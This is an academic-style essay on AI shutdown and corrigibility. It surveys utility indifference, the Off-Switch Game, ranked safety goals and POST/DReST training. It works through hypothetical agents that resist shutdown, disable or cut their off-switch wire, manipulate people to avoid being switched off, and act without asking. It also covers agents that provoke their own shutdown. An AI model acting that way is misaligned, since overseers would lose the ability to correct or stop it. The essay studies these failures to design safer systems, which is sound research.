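The agent must also keep guarding against other kinds of stoppage. A delivery robot that ignores every way it might stop will let its battery run down and drive through deep water. It has to ignore only the stoppages that people intend. Unplugging the robot has the same effect on its task whether a technician does it to stop the robot or a cleaner does it to plug in a vacuum, so the robot would need to understand what each person intended.

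Yudkowsky also argues that a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to keep it. Whether he is right depends on how the system evaluates changes to itself. Suppose the planner could remove its assumption that no shutdown will come. It would then disable the switch and earn 9. If it judges this change using the real chance of shutdown, it compares 9 with 7 and makes the change. If it judges the change under the assumption, it compares 9 with 10 and keeps its code.

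The assumption can therefore prevent its own removal, but only if it governs every decision, including those about the system's own design. Armstrong thought in 2010 that a self-improving AI would normally keep this kind of indifference because it would gain nothing by removing it. An exception he gave was a case where another agent swears to blow up any AI that has this indifference. He also warned that designers would need to take great care to maintain the indifference. A single component that plans with the accurate forecast, such as a helper program the system writes for itself, would be enough to bring back the comparison of 9 with 7.

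### Thornley's theorem

The planner's calculation assumes particular numbers and an agent that multiplies values by probabilities. The philosopher Thornley proved that a similar conclusion holds for a much wider class of agents. His model has no reward function and no learning. It describes an agent that has finished training, so it applies regardless of how the training treated interruptions.

The agent is in a situation where it can do one of three things about its shutdown button. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. These choices change only the chance that the button gets pressed, and don't affect what happens afterwards in either case. Thornley then assumes six things about the agent:

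- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and values its present actions by what it expects to follow.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what results.
- If it likes two outcomes equally, it doesn't mind when some of the probability moves from one to the other.
- Its preferences are consistent in order, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
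- If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers it pressed will reliably try to cause it. Because the agent looks ahead and doesn't care about tampering in itself, its three actions differ to it only in how likely they make each of the same two outcomes. Because it prefers better chances of the outcome it likes, it chooses the action that makes that outcome most likely.

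Suppose the off switch has a 30 per cent chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, 5 per cent if the agent tries to prevent a press, and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. If carrying on is worth 10 and shutdown 0, the three actions have expected values of 7, 9.5 and 1, so the agent tries to prevent a press. If carrying on is worth −2, the expected values are −1.4, −1.9 and −0.2, so the agent tries to get itself shut down. That is also a failure, because people want to decide when to press the switch. Conitzer, who explores giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, warns that such an AI might cause great damage to bring about its shutdown.

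An agent with no preference either way would satisfy all six conditions and have no reason to tamper. Thornley's next theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely be so neutral if they can rank any two prospects or rate them exactly equal. He imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent rates a short life with three facts exactly equal to a long life with three, it must prefer a long life with four facts to that short life, because it prefers four facts to three. Each short life can therefore equal at most one long life, so the agent can be neutral about at most 6 of the 36 pairs and must have a preference about the rest.

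A third theorem shows that an agent may tamper with the button even when doing so requires a sacrifice. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent between shutting down now and shutting down after a step in which it discovers nothing. It will then give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown at the second. A more patient agent will give up more. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, describes this as a trade-off because patience and discrimination among options make an agent useful but can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

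A planner that acts as if no shutdown will come falls outside the main theorem, because it doesn't use its real forecast about the button when it values its actions. Thornley doubts that an agent that breaks the look-ahead condition could be useful, since it wouldn't think even one step ahead. But this planner thinks ahead about everything except the button, so his reason doesn't apply to it. The theorem shows what an agent must give up to be safe, but leaves open whether some way of giving it up would work. Thornley presents the theorems as a guide to finding a solution, though he found no clear candidate on a first look through the conditions.

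### What a request to stop can change

Thorstad replies that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to do anything. He gives the example of his dog, which on a walk would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. The dog has one preference in general and another when its owner has told it to stop.

A request can change an artificial agent's choice in two ways. It can change the agent's beliefs, because people who ask for a shutdown may have noticed a danger that the agent missed. Suppose that after a request the planner gives a 20 per cent chance that carrying on will do damage it values at −100, and an 80 per cent chance that the task will go well. Carrying on is then worth

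0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12,

which is worse than the 0 it gets from shutting down. This agent can satisfy all of Thornley's conditions and still want people to succeed in stopping it.

The agent can also come to care about a request to stop. An agent that respects people's wishes may be indifferent to tampering when nobody has asked for anything, but object to it after someone has asked the agent to stop. This would violate Thornley's condition that the agent doesn't care about tampering in itself.

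A planner that foresees a shutdown request could disable its switch before the request arrives. But if it expects requests to carry information, it has a reason to keep the switch working. Suppose the task is worth 10 if no request comes, and there is a 30 per cent chance of a request, after which carrying on would be worth −12 and stopping would be worth 0. Suppose also that disabling the switch subtracts 1. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and disabling it is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 12 − 1 = 2.4. The Off-Switch Game builds a formal model on a related idea.

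The original comparison of 7 with 9 therefore depends on the unstated assumption that the task is worth 10 whether or not people want to stop it. This is true for Russell's coffee robot, whose goal gives weight only to coffee. Telling that robot about a danger to bystanders changes its beliefs but not its choice. Thorstad accepts that his opponents could answer him in this way, but thinks they would have to argue that advanced systems will be just as indifferent to everything outside their goals. He gives his dog as an example of an agent that doesn't always do what he wants but won't seriously harm him.

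His reply is strongest for the emergencies he has in mind, in which people try to stop a system that is about to cause an existential catastrophe. But many real shutdowns are routine. If a company wants to replace a system with a cheaper one, the request isn't evidence of danger, and the planner is back to comparing 7 with 9. Only respect for the request could then keep it from tampering, and in this example an aversion to tampering worth more than 2 would be enough. If the task were worth 1,000, the planner would be comparing 700 with 999, and the aversion would have to be worth more than 299.

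Thornley argues that an agent's trained aversion to tampering with its off switch may be too weak. It may also be too narrow, since an agent that has learned not to block the button could still talk people out of pressing it or build a decoy. He thinks nobody understands current systems well enough to rule out either failure, which makes this kind of training hard to rely on.

### From useful to likely

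Thorstad also objects to instrumental convergence, the general form of Omohundro's argument. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, would help an agent achieve many different final goals in many different situations. Supporters conclude that agents with such goals are likely to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad replies that whether an agent with several goals acts to stay on depends on how much each goal matters to it and what rule it uses when they conflict. The argument's supporters specify neither. To show that an agent would resist shutdown when its actions are leading to catastrophe, they would also have to account for the fact that a catastrophe would ruin many of the agent's own goals.

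His point about catastrophe matters less for ordinary systems, which could resist an ordinary shutdown without endangering humanity. His point about several goals applies to them directly, because it challenges the premise that nothing else the system values weighs against tampering. It shows that the premise needs evidence, not that it is false. An agent with ten goals may still disable its switch if nine of them benefit from staying on and the tenth is weak.

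Formal versions of the argument face a similar difficulty. A well-known proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues covers what agents would do under many different rearrangements of their values. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most possible values is weak evidence about how a particular agent will behave. Engineers don't choose a system's values at random, and they try to train it to respond to what people ask. Tests on language models can partly show whether they succeed.

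A planner will therefore prevent its shutdown if it foresees the shutdown, counts it as a loss, can easily prevent it and values nothing that outweighs the gain. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that every capable system will meet all these conditions. But people can't assume that a given system is safe without knowing how much weight it gives to their requests and whether it would still give them that weight when more is at stake.

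Even if Thorstad is right about advanced systems, the 2016 proofs still don't carry over to them. His agent accepts shutdown because it treats a request as evidence about the world or as something to respect, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's agents accept interruption because it has no lasting effect on what they learn. Designers can't simply combine the two approaches, since an agent that plans as if nobody will ever stop it also ignores what it could have learned from people wanting to stop it.

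## Is it enough that a system does not mind being interrupted?

Even if engineers built a general-purpose system that met the 2016 definition, it might still fail to keep its off switch working, and the definition can even require it to damage the switch. A safely interruptible agent must end up doing as well as the best policy for a world in which nobody interrupts it again. If a robot could do its job slightly better by taking the wire from its off switch and using it elsewhere, the best policy is to take the wire, and a robot that left the wire alone forever would not meet the definition.

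Planners can have the same fault, and there the arithmetic is easy to follow.

### A payment for being shut down

In 2010, Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI that turned against people. An ordinary AI would plan to seize the detonator first. Armstrong wanted to change the AI's values so that it valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on. Seizing the detonator would then complicate its plan without any benefit.

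Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, built this idea into a model with three steps. The agent acts, people either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It has an ordinary goal, N, for when nobody presses the button, and a shutdown goal, S, for when somebody does. Its score is

N if nobody presses the button

S + f if somebody presses it

where f is a payment that depends on the agent's first action:

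f = (expected N if nobody presses) − (expected S if somebody presses)

This is utility indifference. The payment makes the two cases equal in value, so the agent gains nothing by making either more likely. The earlier planner, with a task worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance of shutdown, compared 7 with 9 and disabled its switch. With the payment, leaving the switch alone is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0 + 10) = 10

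and disabling it is worth 9, so the planner leaves it alone.

Fixed compensation for being shut down would not be enough. If the agent won a lottery and could achieve far more, the compensation would be too small and the agent would resist shutdown. If its prospects got worse, the compensation would be too large, and the agent might deliberately cause harm to make people press the button. The agent therefore has to recalculate the compensation, f, as its situation changes.

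Soares and colleagues proved that this agent pursues the shutdown goal once someone presses the button. Until then, it acts exactly like an agent that has only the ordinary goal and is certain that nobody will press it.

### Why an indifferent agent lets its switch break

An agent that acts as if nobody will press the button has no incentive to keep the button working. Suppose a wire carries the stop command to a robot's motors, and the shutdown goal scores −100 if the motors keep running after a press. The robot can gain 0.5 by cutting the wire and using it for its task. If the wire is already broken, the robot can mend it, but loses 1 by doing so.

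| Robot's choice | N if nobody presses | S if somebody presses | Payment f | Value in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a working wire alone | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Cut the wire and use it | 10.5 | −100 | 110.5 | 10.5 |
| Leave a broken wire alone | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |
| Mend the broken wire | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The robot cuts a working wire and won't repair a broken one. Making the shutdown goal harsher doesn't help, because the compensation rises to offset whatever the robot loses. Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, the agent will give up any amount of its ability to shut down for even the smallest gain toward its ordinary goal.

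The same holds for systems that the agent builds. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent on a construction project that writes the software for the heavy machinery but won't spend even a moment making the machines stop when someone presses the button. They trace this to a conflict between two of their requirements. They wanted the agent to pursue its ordinary goal until someone pressed the button, and also to preserve its shutdown behaviour, which takes time and effort away from that goal.

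The agent may also press its own button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given no press is 10, and the payment raises the score after a press to 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though being shut down after tails does nothing to prevent tails.

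Armstrong had recommended tying indifference to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the agent can't change. But an agent can influence a person's decision to press a button, or link it to other events. An article on the proposal at the reference site Arbital describes a variant that gives the pressed case a fixed weight of 25 per cent. That agent would act as if it could give a lottery ticket a 75 per cent chance of winning by committing to press the button if the ticket lost.

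A Q-learning agent gains nothing from such an arm. It values tails at 0 whether or not an override follows, because it receives no compensating reward for being interrupted. The 2016 approach does better than utility indifference on this point.

### What people want from a correctable system

Soares and colleagues set out five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. Their broader description of corrigibility adds that the agent should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and should not manipulate or deceive its programmers.

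| Requirement | Does safe interruptibility meet it? | Does utility indifference meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down when someone presses the button | Partly: it covers temporary overrides, which become reliable only over time | Yes |
| Don't try to prevent the pressing | Partly: past overrides teach no avoidance, but the agent may resist a power cut | Not always |
| Don't try to cause the pressing | Yes, for overrides | Not always |
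| Build only successors that obey shutdown commands | No | No |
| Otherwise pursue the ordinary goal | Yes, in the limit | Yes |
| Repair the switch or report the fault | No | No |
| Don't manipulate or deceive | No | No |

Safe interruptibility best meets the requirements for how the agent reacts to the button. It doesn't meet the requirements for keeping the button useful, which matter more for a system that can write software, hire contractors and talk to its supervisors.

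Even the five formal requirements may not be enough. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), by Holtman, presents agents that satisfy all five and a sixth that he adds, but it also gives a case where such an agent is still less corrigible than people would like.

### Preparing for shutdown without steering it

A variant called causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, corrects several of these faults. The agent evaluates each plan twice, once as if something outside its control had fixed the answer at "no shutdown", and once as if it had fixed the answer at "shutdown". It then adds the two scores. With equal weights, the wire example becomes

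leave a working wire alone: 10 + 0 = 10

cut it: 10.5 − 100 = −89.5

mend a broken wire: 9 + 0 = 9

leave it broken: 10 − 100 = −90

This robot protects the wire and repairs it. It also has no reason to use the arm, because forcing the answer to be "no shutdown" leaves the coin's chances at 50 per cent.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, compared the two kinds of indifference in a model where the agent acts, a person decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent decides whether to obey. Shutdown counts as complete only if any systems the agent has created also stop. They defined a standard called shutdown instructability, with three conditions. The agent must always shut down when told to. It must ensure that the person is vigilant, meaning that the person asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse on average. And shutting it down must never leave the person worse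 off than a neutral baseline, so the agent can't protect itself by becoming indispensable. They proved that an agent meeting all three conditions has an expected value for the person of at least zero.

The proof for utility indifference establishes only a weaker form of obedience, and only under four conditions. Two of these assume much of what the designers want: whatever is best for the ordinary task must leave the person vigilant and the agent able to shut down. The latter requirement fails in the wire example, because the best action for the task is to cut the wire. Causal indifference only needs some obedient plan to exist, but its proof must still assume that the agent's preferred plan leaves the person vigilant.

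That assumption can fail even if the agent is indifferent to what the person decides. In one example, manipulating a person brings the system some extra reward and may also stop the person from requesting a shutdown they would prefer. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person for the extra reward, because they have no reason to avoid influencing the decision, and then obey whatever request they get. The result is worth −1/4 to the person on average, compared with 0 for shutting the system down.

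Carey and Everitt also give an algorithm that imposes their three conditions directly. To run it, the designers would need to know the person's true values. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who knew these values could instead build a system to maximise them.

### Ranking the switch above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate goals and makes the safety goals outweigh the task. In order of weight, they are to wait for a person's approval, preserve access to the off switch, tell the truth, avoid side effects that close off future options, and do the task. The agent maximises

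α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

where each U is the score for one goal and each α is its weight. The gaps between the weights must be large enough that the agent can't make up for acting without permission by doing better on the task.

For example, weights of 47, 30, 24, 23 and 1 can satisfy the conditions if no task is worth more than 11. Acting without approval changes U₁ from 1 to −1, which lowers the agent's total score by 94. Cutting the wire adds 0.5 for the task but subtracts 30 for the switch goal. Nayebi proved that in a game with one round, an agent with suitable weights always waits for approval, keeps the switch working and tells the truth, even if people make mistakes or know less than the agent.

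But the formula for the switch goal needs correcting. It counts the switch as working if a stop command leads to a shutdown state, but it defines shutdown states to include whatever follows a stop command. Taken literally, the formula counts the switch as working in every state, so the penalty is always zero. Even on the reading Nayebi evidently intended, it penalises any change in the chance that the switch works, including an improvement, so the robot would lose 30 points for mending its broken wire.

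Designers could instead reward the agent for keeping its off switch working. But Soares and colleagues warned against making this its overriding priority, because the agent might then use huge resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

Nayebi's theorem for many rounds is much weaker than it first appears, because it covers only agents that barely plan ahead. It allows for errors in the learned goals and in planning, but it requires every safety margin to exceed the most that the agent could gain or lose in later rounds. That amount is more than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, because each of the four safety weights is at least α₄. The narrowest margin is smaller than α₄, so it can exceed that amount only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent gives a reward two steps away less than 1/81 of its full weight.

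The theorem also shows that the chance of a failure is at most the size of the errors times several factors, one of which grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, that factor is about 1.1 billion. A failure in the tenth round barely affects the discounted score, so a tiny planning error is enough to allow it.

Nayebi assumes that the agent copies its five goals into every system it creates. If an attacker can change those goals, no program can decide in every case whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi regards the remaining difficulty as the ordinary machine learning problem of learning accurate scores for honesty, side effects and the other goals. Soares and colleagues were suspicious of designs that add penalties for bad behaviour, because an agent that still has an incentive to reach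 the forbidden result will search for ways around the definition of bad behaviour. Giving a penalty a large weight makes it hard to outweigh but doesn't correct errors in that definition.

### Giving the agent a reason to want the switch

A reader commenting on the Arbital article objects that indifference treats the symptoms of a deeper problem, and that corrigibility should come from something like intellectual humility. *The Off-Switch Game* models a similar idea with a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the off switch, turn itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it act or switch it off.

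Let U be the action's value to the person, with 0 for switching off. A perfectly rational person who knows U allows the action only when U is at least 0. Waiting for the person's decision is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as much as the robot would get by acting at once or switching off. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, waiting is strictly better.

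The philosopher Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, and her average value is then 30. Asking is worth

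0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

Rob therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, which an indifferent agent lacks. Suppose the wire to the switch were broken and mending it would reduce the value by 1. Mending it and asking would then have a value of 17, and booking at once would have a value of 10, so Rob would mend the wire.

This reason gets weaker as Rob becomes more confident. Suppose Rob thinks the value is between −10 and 90. Booking is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Asking is better by only 0.5, so Rob still asks if doing so loses no value, but won't mend the wire if that loses 1.

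The result also depends on Rob being able to learn something about the hotel from Alice's decision. If she pressed the switch at random, he would learn nothing from it, and waiting would never be better than the better of his other two options.

### When the robot thinks it knows better

Alice may also be wrong about what she wants, or Rob may misunderstand her. Neth supposes that her answer is misleading with probability ε. For the two ranges, asking is then worth

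18 − 26ε and 40.5 − 41ε.

| Rob's belief about the hotel's value | Book without asking | Ask, if answers are always right | Rob stops asking when errors exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | about 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | about 1.2% |

With an error rate of 2 per cent, the confident Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer but would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth uses this case to distinguish learning from deferring. Free information can't make Rob's expected outcome worse if Rob can ignore it, but deferring means giving up that option.

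*The Off-Switch Game* derives a more general formula for people who make mistakes, assuming that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² × (how strongly the person's choice depends on U) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The more uncertain a robot is about what people want, and the fewer mistakes they make, the more reason it has to let them switch it off. But designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

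Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler, where an off switch would be irresponsible. Neth accepts that ignoring a mistaken person can be sensible if the robot's beliefs are reasonable. But the Off-Switch Game was meant to help because people find it hard to specify their values correctly. If the robot defers only when it has sensible beliefs about those values, designers face much the same problem again. The robot has the least reason to defer when it is confident and wrong, which is when people most need the switch.

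Neth raises another problem that applies even if Alice's answers are perfect. The argument assumes that Rob maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may rationally avoid information that could mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic agent might expect to update incorrectly.

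### When the robot knows things the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption but keeps a rational person who shares the robot's goal. In the paper's example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The assistant can see whether the code is old or modern, and only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

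| Person's version | Run old code | Run modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so the person agrees. The overall average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person knows this plan, so they can infer that any question is about modern code, and they agree only on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Under the best plan, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though both want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

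Giving the person more information can make this worse. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number, but when the person can see the whole number, the best plan has the assistant run one type of code without asking. Garber and colleagues found that an extra message between the assistant and the person can have the same effect. Always deferring is guaranteed to be among the best plans if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, but a person couldn't absorb everything observed by a system that reads millions of documents.

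Nayebi's ranking avoids the problem by making the assistant always ask. In the file example, this lowers the average result from 7/4 to 1. Designers who want the switch to work in every case have to accept such a loss, because an agent that only maximizes the expected result will sometimes bypass the person.

### Which assumptions fit a general system better

None of these results requires an agent to return to the same state, keep trying every action or learn forever. Most concern an agent that has a model of the world and makes one or two choices. In that respect they suit a general-purpose system better than the 2016 theorem about Q-learning does, because a general-purpose system may face a particular shutdown only once.

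But these approaches assume much more about the agent's goals. Utility indifference needs a goal that designers can write down and adjust by adding compensating utility. Causal indifference also needs a model in which the agent can treat a person's decision as fixed. Nayebi's agent needs accurate scores in every situation it could meet, and the robot in the Off-Switch Game has to aim at the person's good. Neth thinks proofs of this kind face a dilemma, because the strong assumptions that allow useful guarantees may not describe real systems, and weaker assumptions that describe more systems guarantee little.

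The assumptions of the Off-Switch Game are the easiest to meet approximately. A robot that is quite unsure about the hotel still asks Alice even if a quarter of her answers are wrong, and it gains enough from asking to make repairing the switch worthwhile. Utility indifference has no such margin, because the agent will cut the wire for even the smallest gain. The Off-Switch Game therefore gives a better reason to expect a general system to maintain its switch, but only while the system is unsure of itself and expects people to judge well. A ranking like Nayebi's, if its definitions were right, would hold even when the system was confident.

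Engineers can't install either design directly in a language model, so they have to train the behaviour through examples and feedback.

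## Does shutdown training generalise beyond the cases it was trained on?

Training covers a limited number of situations, and a general-purpose system will meet others in use. Orseau and Armstrong's theorem about Q-learning avoids this problem by assuming that the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever, so in the limit no state is new to it. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) point out that without this condition, a safely interruptible learning rule ensures only that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown. The agent might still generalise badly and resist shutdown after its release.

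A Q-learning table gives no guidance about a state the agent has never visited, because the entry for that state still holds the initial value the designers chose. A neural network does produce an estimate for a new state, based on what it learned elsewhere, but researchers disagree about how far to trust it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) sets aside how training handled interruptions and looks only at whether the finished policy ever picks an action that would let the agent evade shutdown.

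### Many goals fit the same training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) starts from a failure in a video game called CoinRun. Researchers had rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level, so the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end fit the training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

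Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's trained behaviour is optimal. They assume that the agent learns one of these at random, each equally likely. They then place the agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. The training therefore places no limits on the rewards for any state it can reach from there.

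Suppose a robot enters an unfamiliar building. It can shut down at the door, or go to one of three rooms and stay there. Its goal gives a single reward of 12 for shutting down and 1 for each step in any room. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in a room forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the robot shuts down. Now swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the rooms:

| Robot's goal | Value of shutdown | Value of room A | Value of room B | Value of room C | Robot's choice |
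|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Shut down |
| Swapped with A | 1 | 120 | 10 | 10 | Room A |
| Swapped with B | 1 | 10 | 120 | 10 | Room B |
| Swapped with C | 1 | 10 | 10 | 120 | Room C |

All four goals fit the training equally well, but only one leads the robot to shut down. The swap works because the robot collects the reward for shutdown once but can collect the reward for a room repeatedly. Krakovna and Kramar proved that if there are n places where the agent can collect a reward repeatedly, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead it to avoid shutdown, which is at least 99 per cent of them when there are 99 rooms.

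A place counts towards n only if the agent can expect more than one discounted visit to it. If the robot needs ten steps to reach a room and can return only every ten steps, the discounted number of visits is about 0.6 when γ is 0.9, so the room doesn't count. When γ is 0.99, the number is about 9.6, so the room does count. The proof therefore applies most strongly to patient agents, whose γ is close to 1.

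The rewards must also not be negative. Suppose the robot gets −1 per step in every room and −5 once for shutting down. Staying in a room is worth −10 in total, so the robot shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down worth −1, which gives the robot even more reason to choose it. Krakovna and Kramar list non-negative rewards among their simplifying assumptions, along with the equal chances and the agent learning a goal at all, and they ask for research on how likely each is to hold.

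### Do learned concepts settle new cases?

Thorstad disputes the assumption of equal chances. He argues that most people who came across someone's unattended pet albino snake would walk away, even if they had never been in that situation. Having the option to steal the snake, kill it or use it to frighten children would make little difference. On Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, an artificial agent would have at most an even chance of walking away, and each extra option would lower that chance. Thorstad replies that current systems learn what snakes and theft are, and that a model which wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. An agent could similarly learn from earlier cases that it should honour requests to shut down.

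I think he is right about the equal chances. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly argues that any such theorem gives only limited support to a general claim about what agents will pursue if it depends on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or surroundings.

But the CoinRun agent had learned the wrong rule, and that rule still applied to new levels. An agent that has always stopped when someone pressed a red button might have learned to stop when people want it to, to stop when it sees a red button, or to stop when disobedience would be punished. Each of these rules applies to new cases, but they lead to different actions if a person asks the agent to stop by email. Thorstad accepts that performance in new situations isn't perfect, and that it would be reasonable to worry if training included few shutdown requests. He denies only that Krakovna and Kramar's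 theorem supports that worry.

Researchers could test the two views by training many copies of an agent on the same shutdown data, each from different random starting weights, and counting how many shut down in an unfamiliar building. If training picks at random among the goals that fit the data, no more than a quarter should shut down when there are three rooms, and about one in a hundred when there are 99. If Thorstad is right, the number of rooms should matter little. Random goals would also make the copies fail in different ways, whereas a wrongly learned concept could make nearly all of them ignore the email.

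### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Elliott Thornley accepts that training may produce the wrong goals. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he argues that a general aversion to resisting shutdown is complicated to learn because it depends on what people want. For example, an agent that avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by satisfying the user is not. He expects simpler conditions to be easier to instil, and proposes one called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

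A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that makes up one possible "life" of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent satisfies POST if

1. it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and
2. it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

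This offers a way around Thornley's earlier result that a useful agent will rarely be neutral about shutdown. Unlike his fact-finding agent, a POST agent doesn't rate a short life equal to any long one. It always chooses four facts over three when both lives are long, but chooses at random between a short life and either long one. Thornley compares this to someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still has none when chocolate chips are added to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips.

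Outside a test environment, an agent can rarely choose exactly how long it will run. Its actions only make shutdown at a given moment more or less likely. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, POST leads an agent to act as if it could not affect those probabilities. It still takes them into account, so it can have a reason to save its work, unlike an agent that plans as if it will never be shut down.

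An example from the later experiments shows the difference this makes. An AI is drafting a speech for a mayor. There is a 60 per cent chance that people will shut it down early, in which case the draft will score 4, and a 40 per cent chance that it will run for longer and score 9. It can spend some of its time on changing these chances to 30 and 70 per cent, but the draft will then score only 3 or 8. The expected scores are

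leave the chances alone: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0

change them: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5

An agent that maximises its expected score changes the chances. A neutral agent compares 4 with 3 and 9 with 8. Interfering makes the draft worse however long the agent runs, so it leaves the chances alone.

This argument assumes, among other things, that resisting shutdown always involves some loss to the agent. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that broke the pattern to a person who decides to settle a question by tossing a coin and then pays to have the coin weighted. But resistance can involve no loss, or even bring a gain. The robot that gains 0.5 by cutting the wire to its off switch and reusing the wire elsewhere does better whether its life is short or long. As long as both lengths remain possible, a neutral agent will cut the wire, just as an agent with utility indifference would.

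A reply in the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* similarly concedes that POST alone doesn't stop an agent from building other agents if doing so helps at every trajectory length. The reply adds that exact copies of the agent would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing.

### How the DReST reward works

In an ordinary MDP, some best policy always makes the same choice in the same state, so normal training gives an agent no reason to choose at random. Thornley and colleagues create a reason with a reward called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row, collecting coins, and earns less if it keeps choosing lives of the same length. It can't observe or remember its earlier choices. For a coin of value c in game i, it receives

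λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier games in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect at that length.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in each of the first four games. In the fifth, a perfect long game earns 0.9^(4 − 2) = 0.81 and a perfect short one earns 0.9^(0 − 2), or about 1.23. The agent would earn the most by alternating, but it can't because it doesn't remember its choices. Thornley and colleagues proved that, for such an agent, every optimal policy for this reward chooses each length with equal probability and then collects as many coins as possible.

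They score agents on two measures. If L is the length of the agent's life and C the coins it collects, with later coins discounted, then

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × (expected C at length l) / (highest possible expected C at length l)

Both sums are over all the lengths l. With two lengths, Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one nine times out of ten, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is 1 if the agent always collects everything it could in the time it had.

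DReST also fills a gap in the 2016 work by training agents with policy gradients, which Orseau and Armstrong did not know how to make safely interruptible. Thornley and colleagues use policy gradients because standard versions of Q-learning can't learn to choose at random in the required way. Developers also use policy gradients to train language models.

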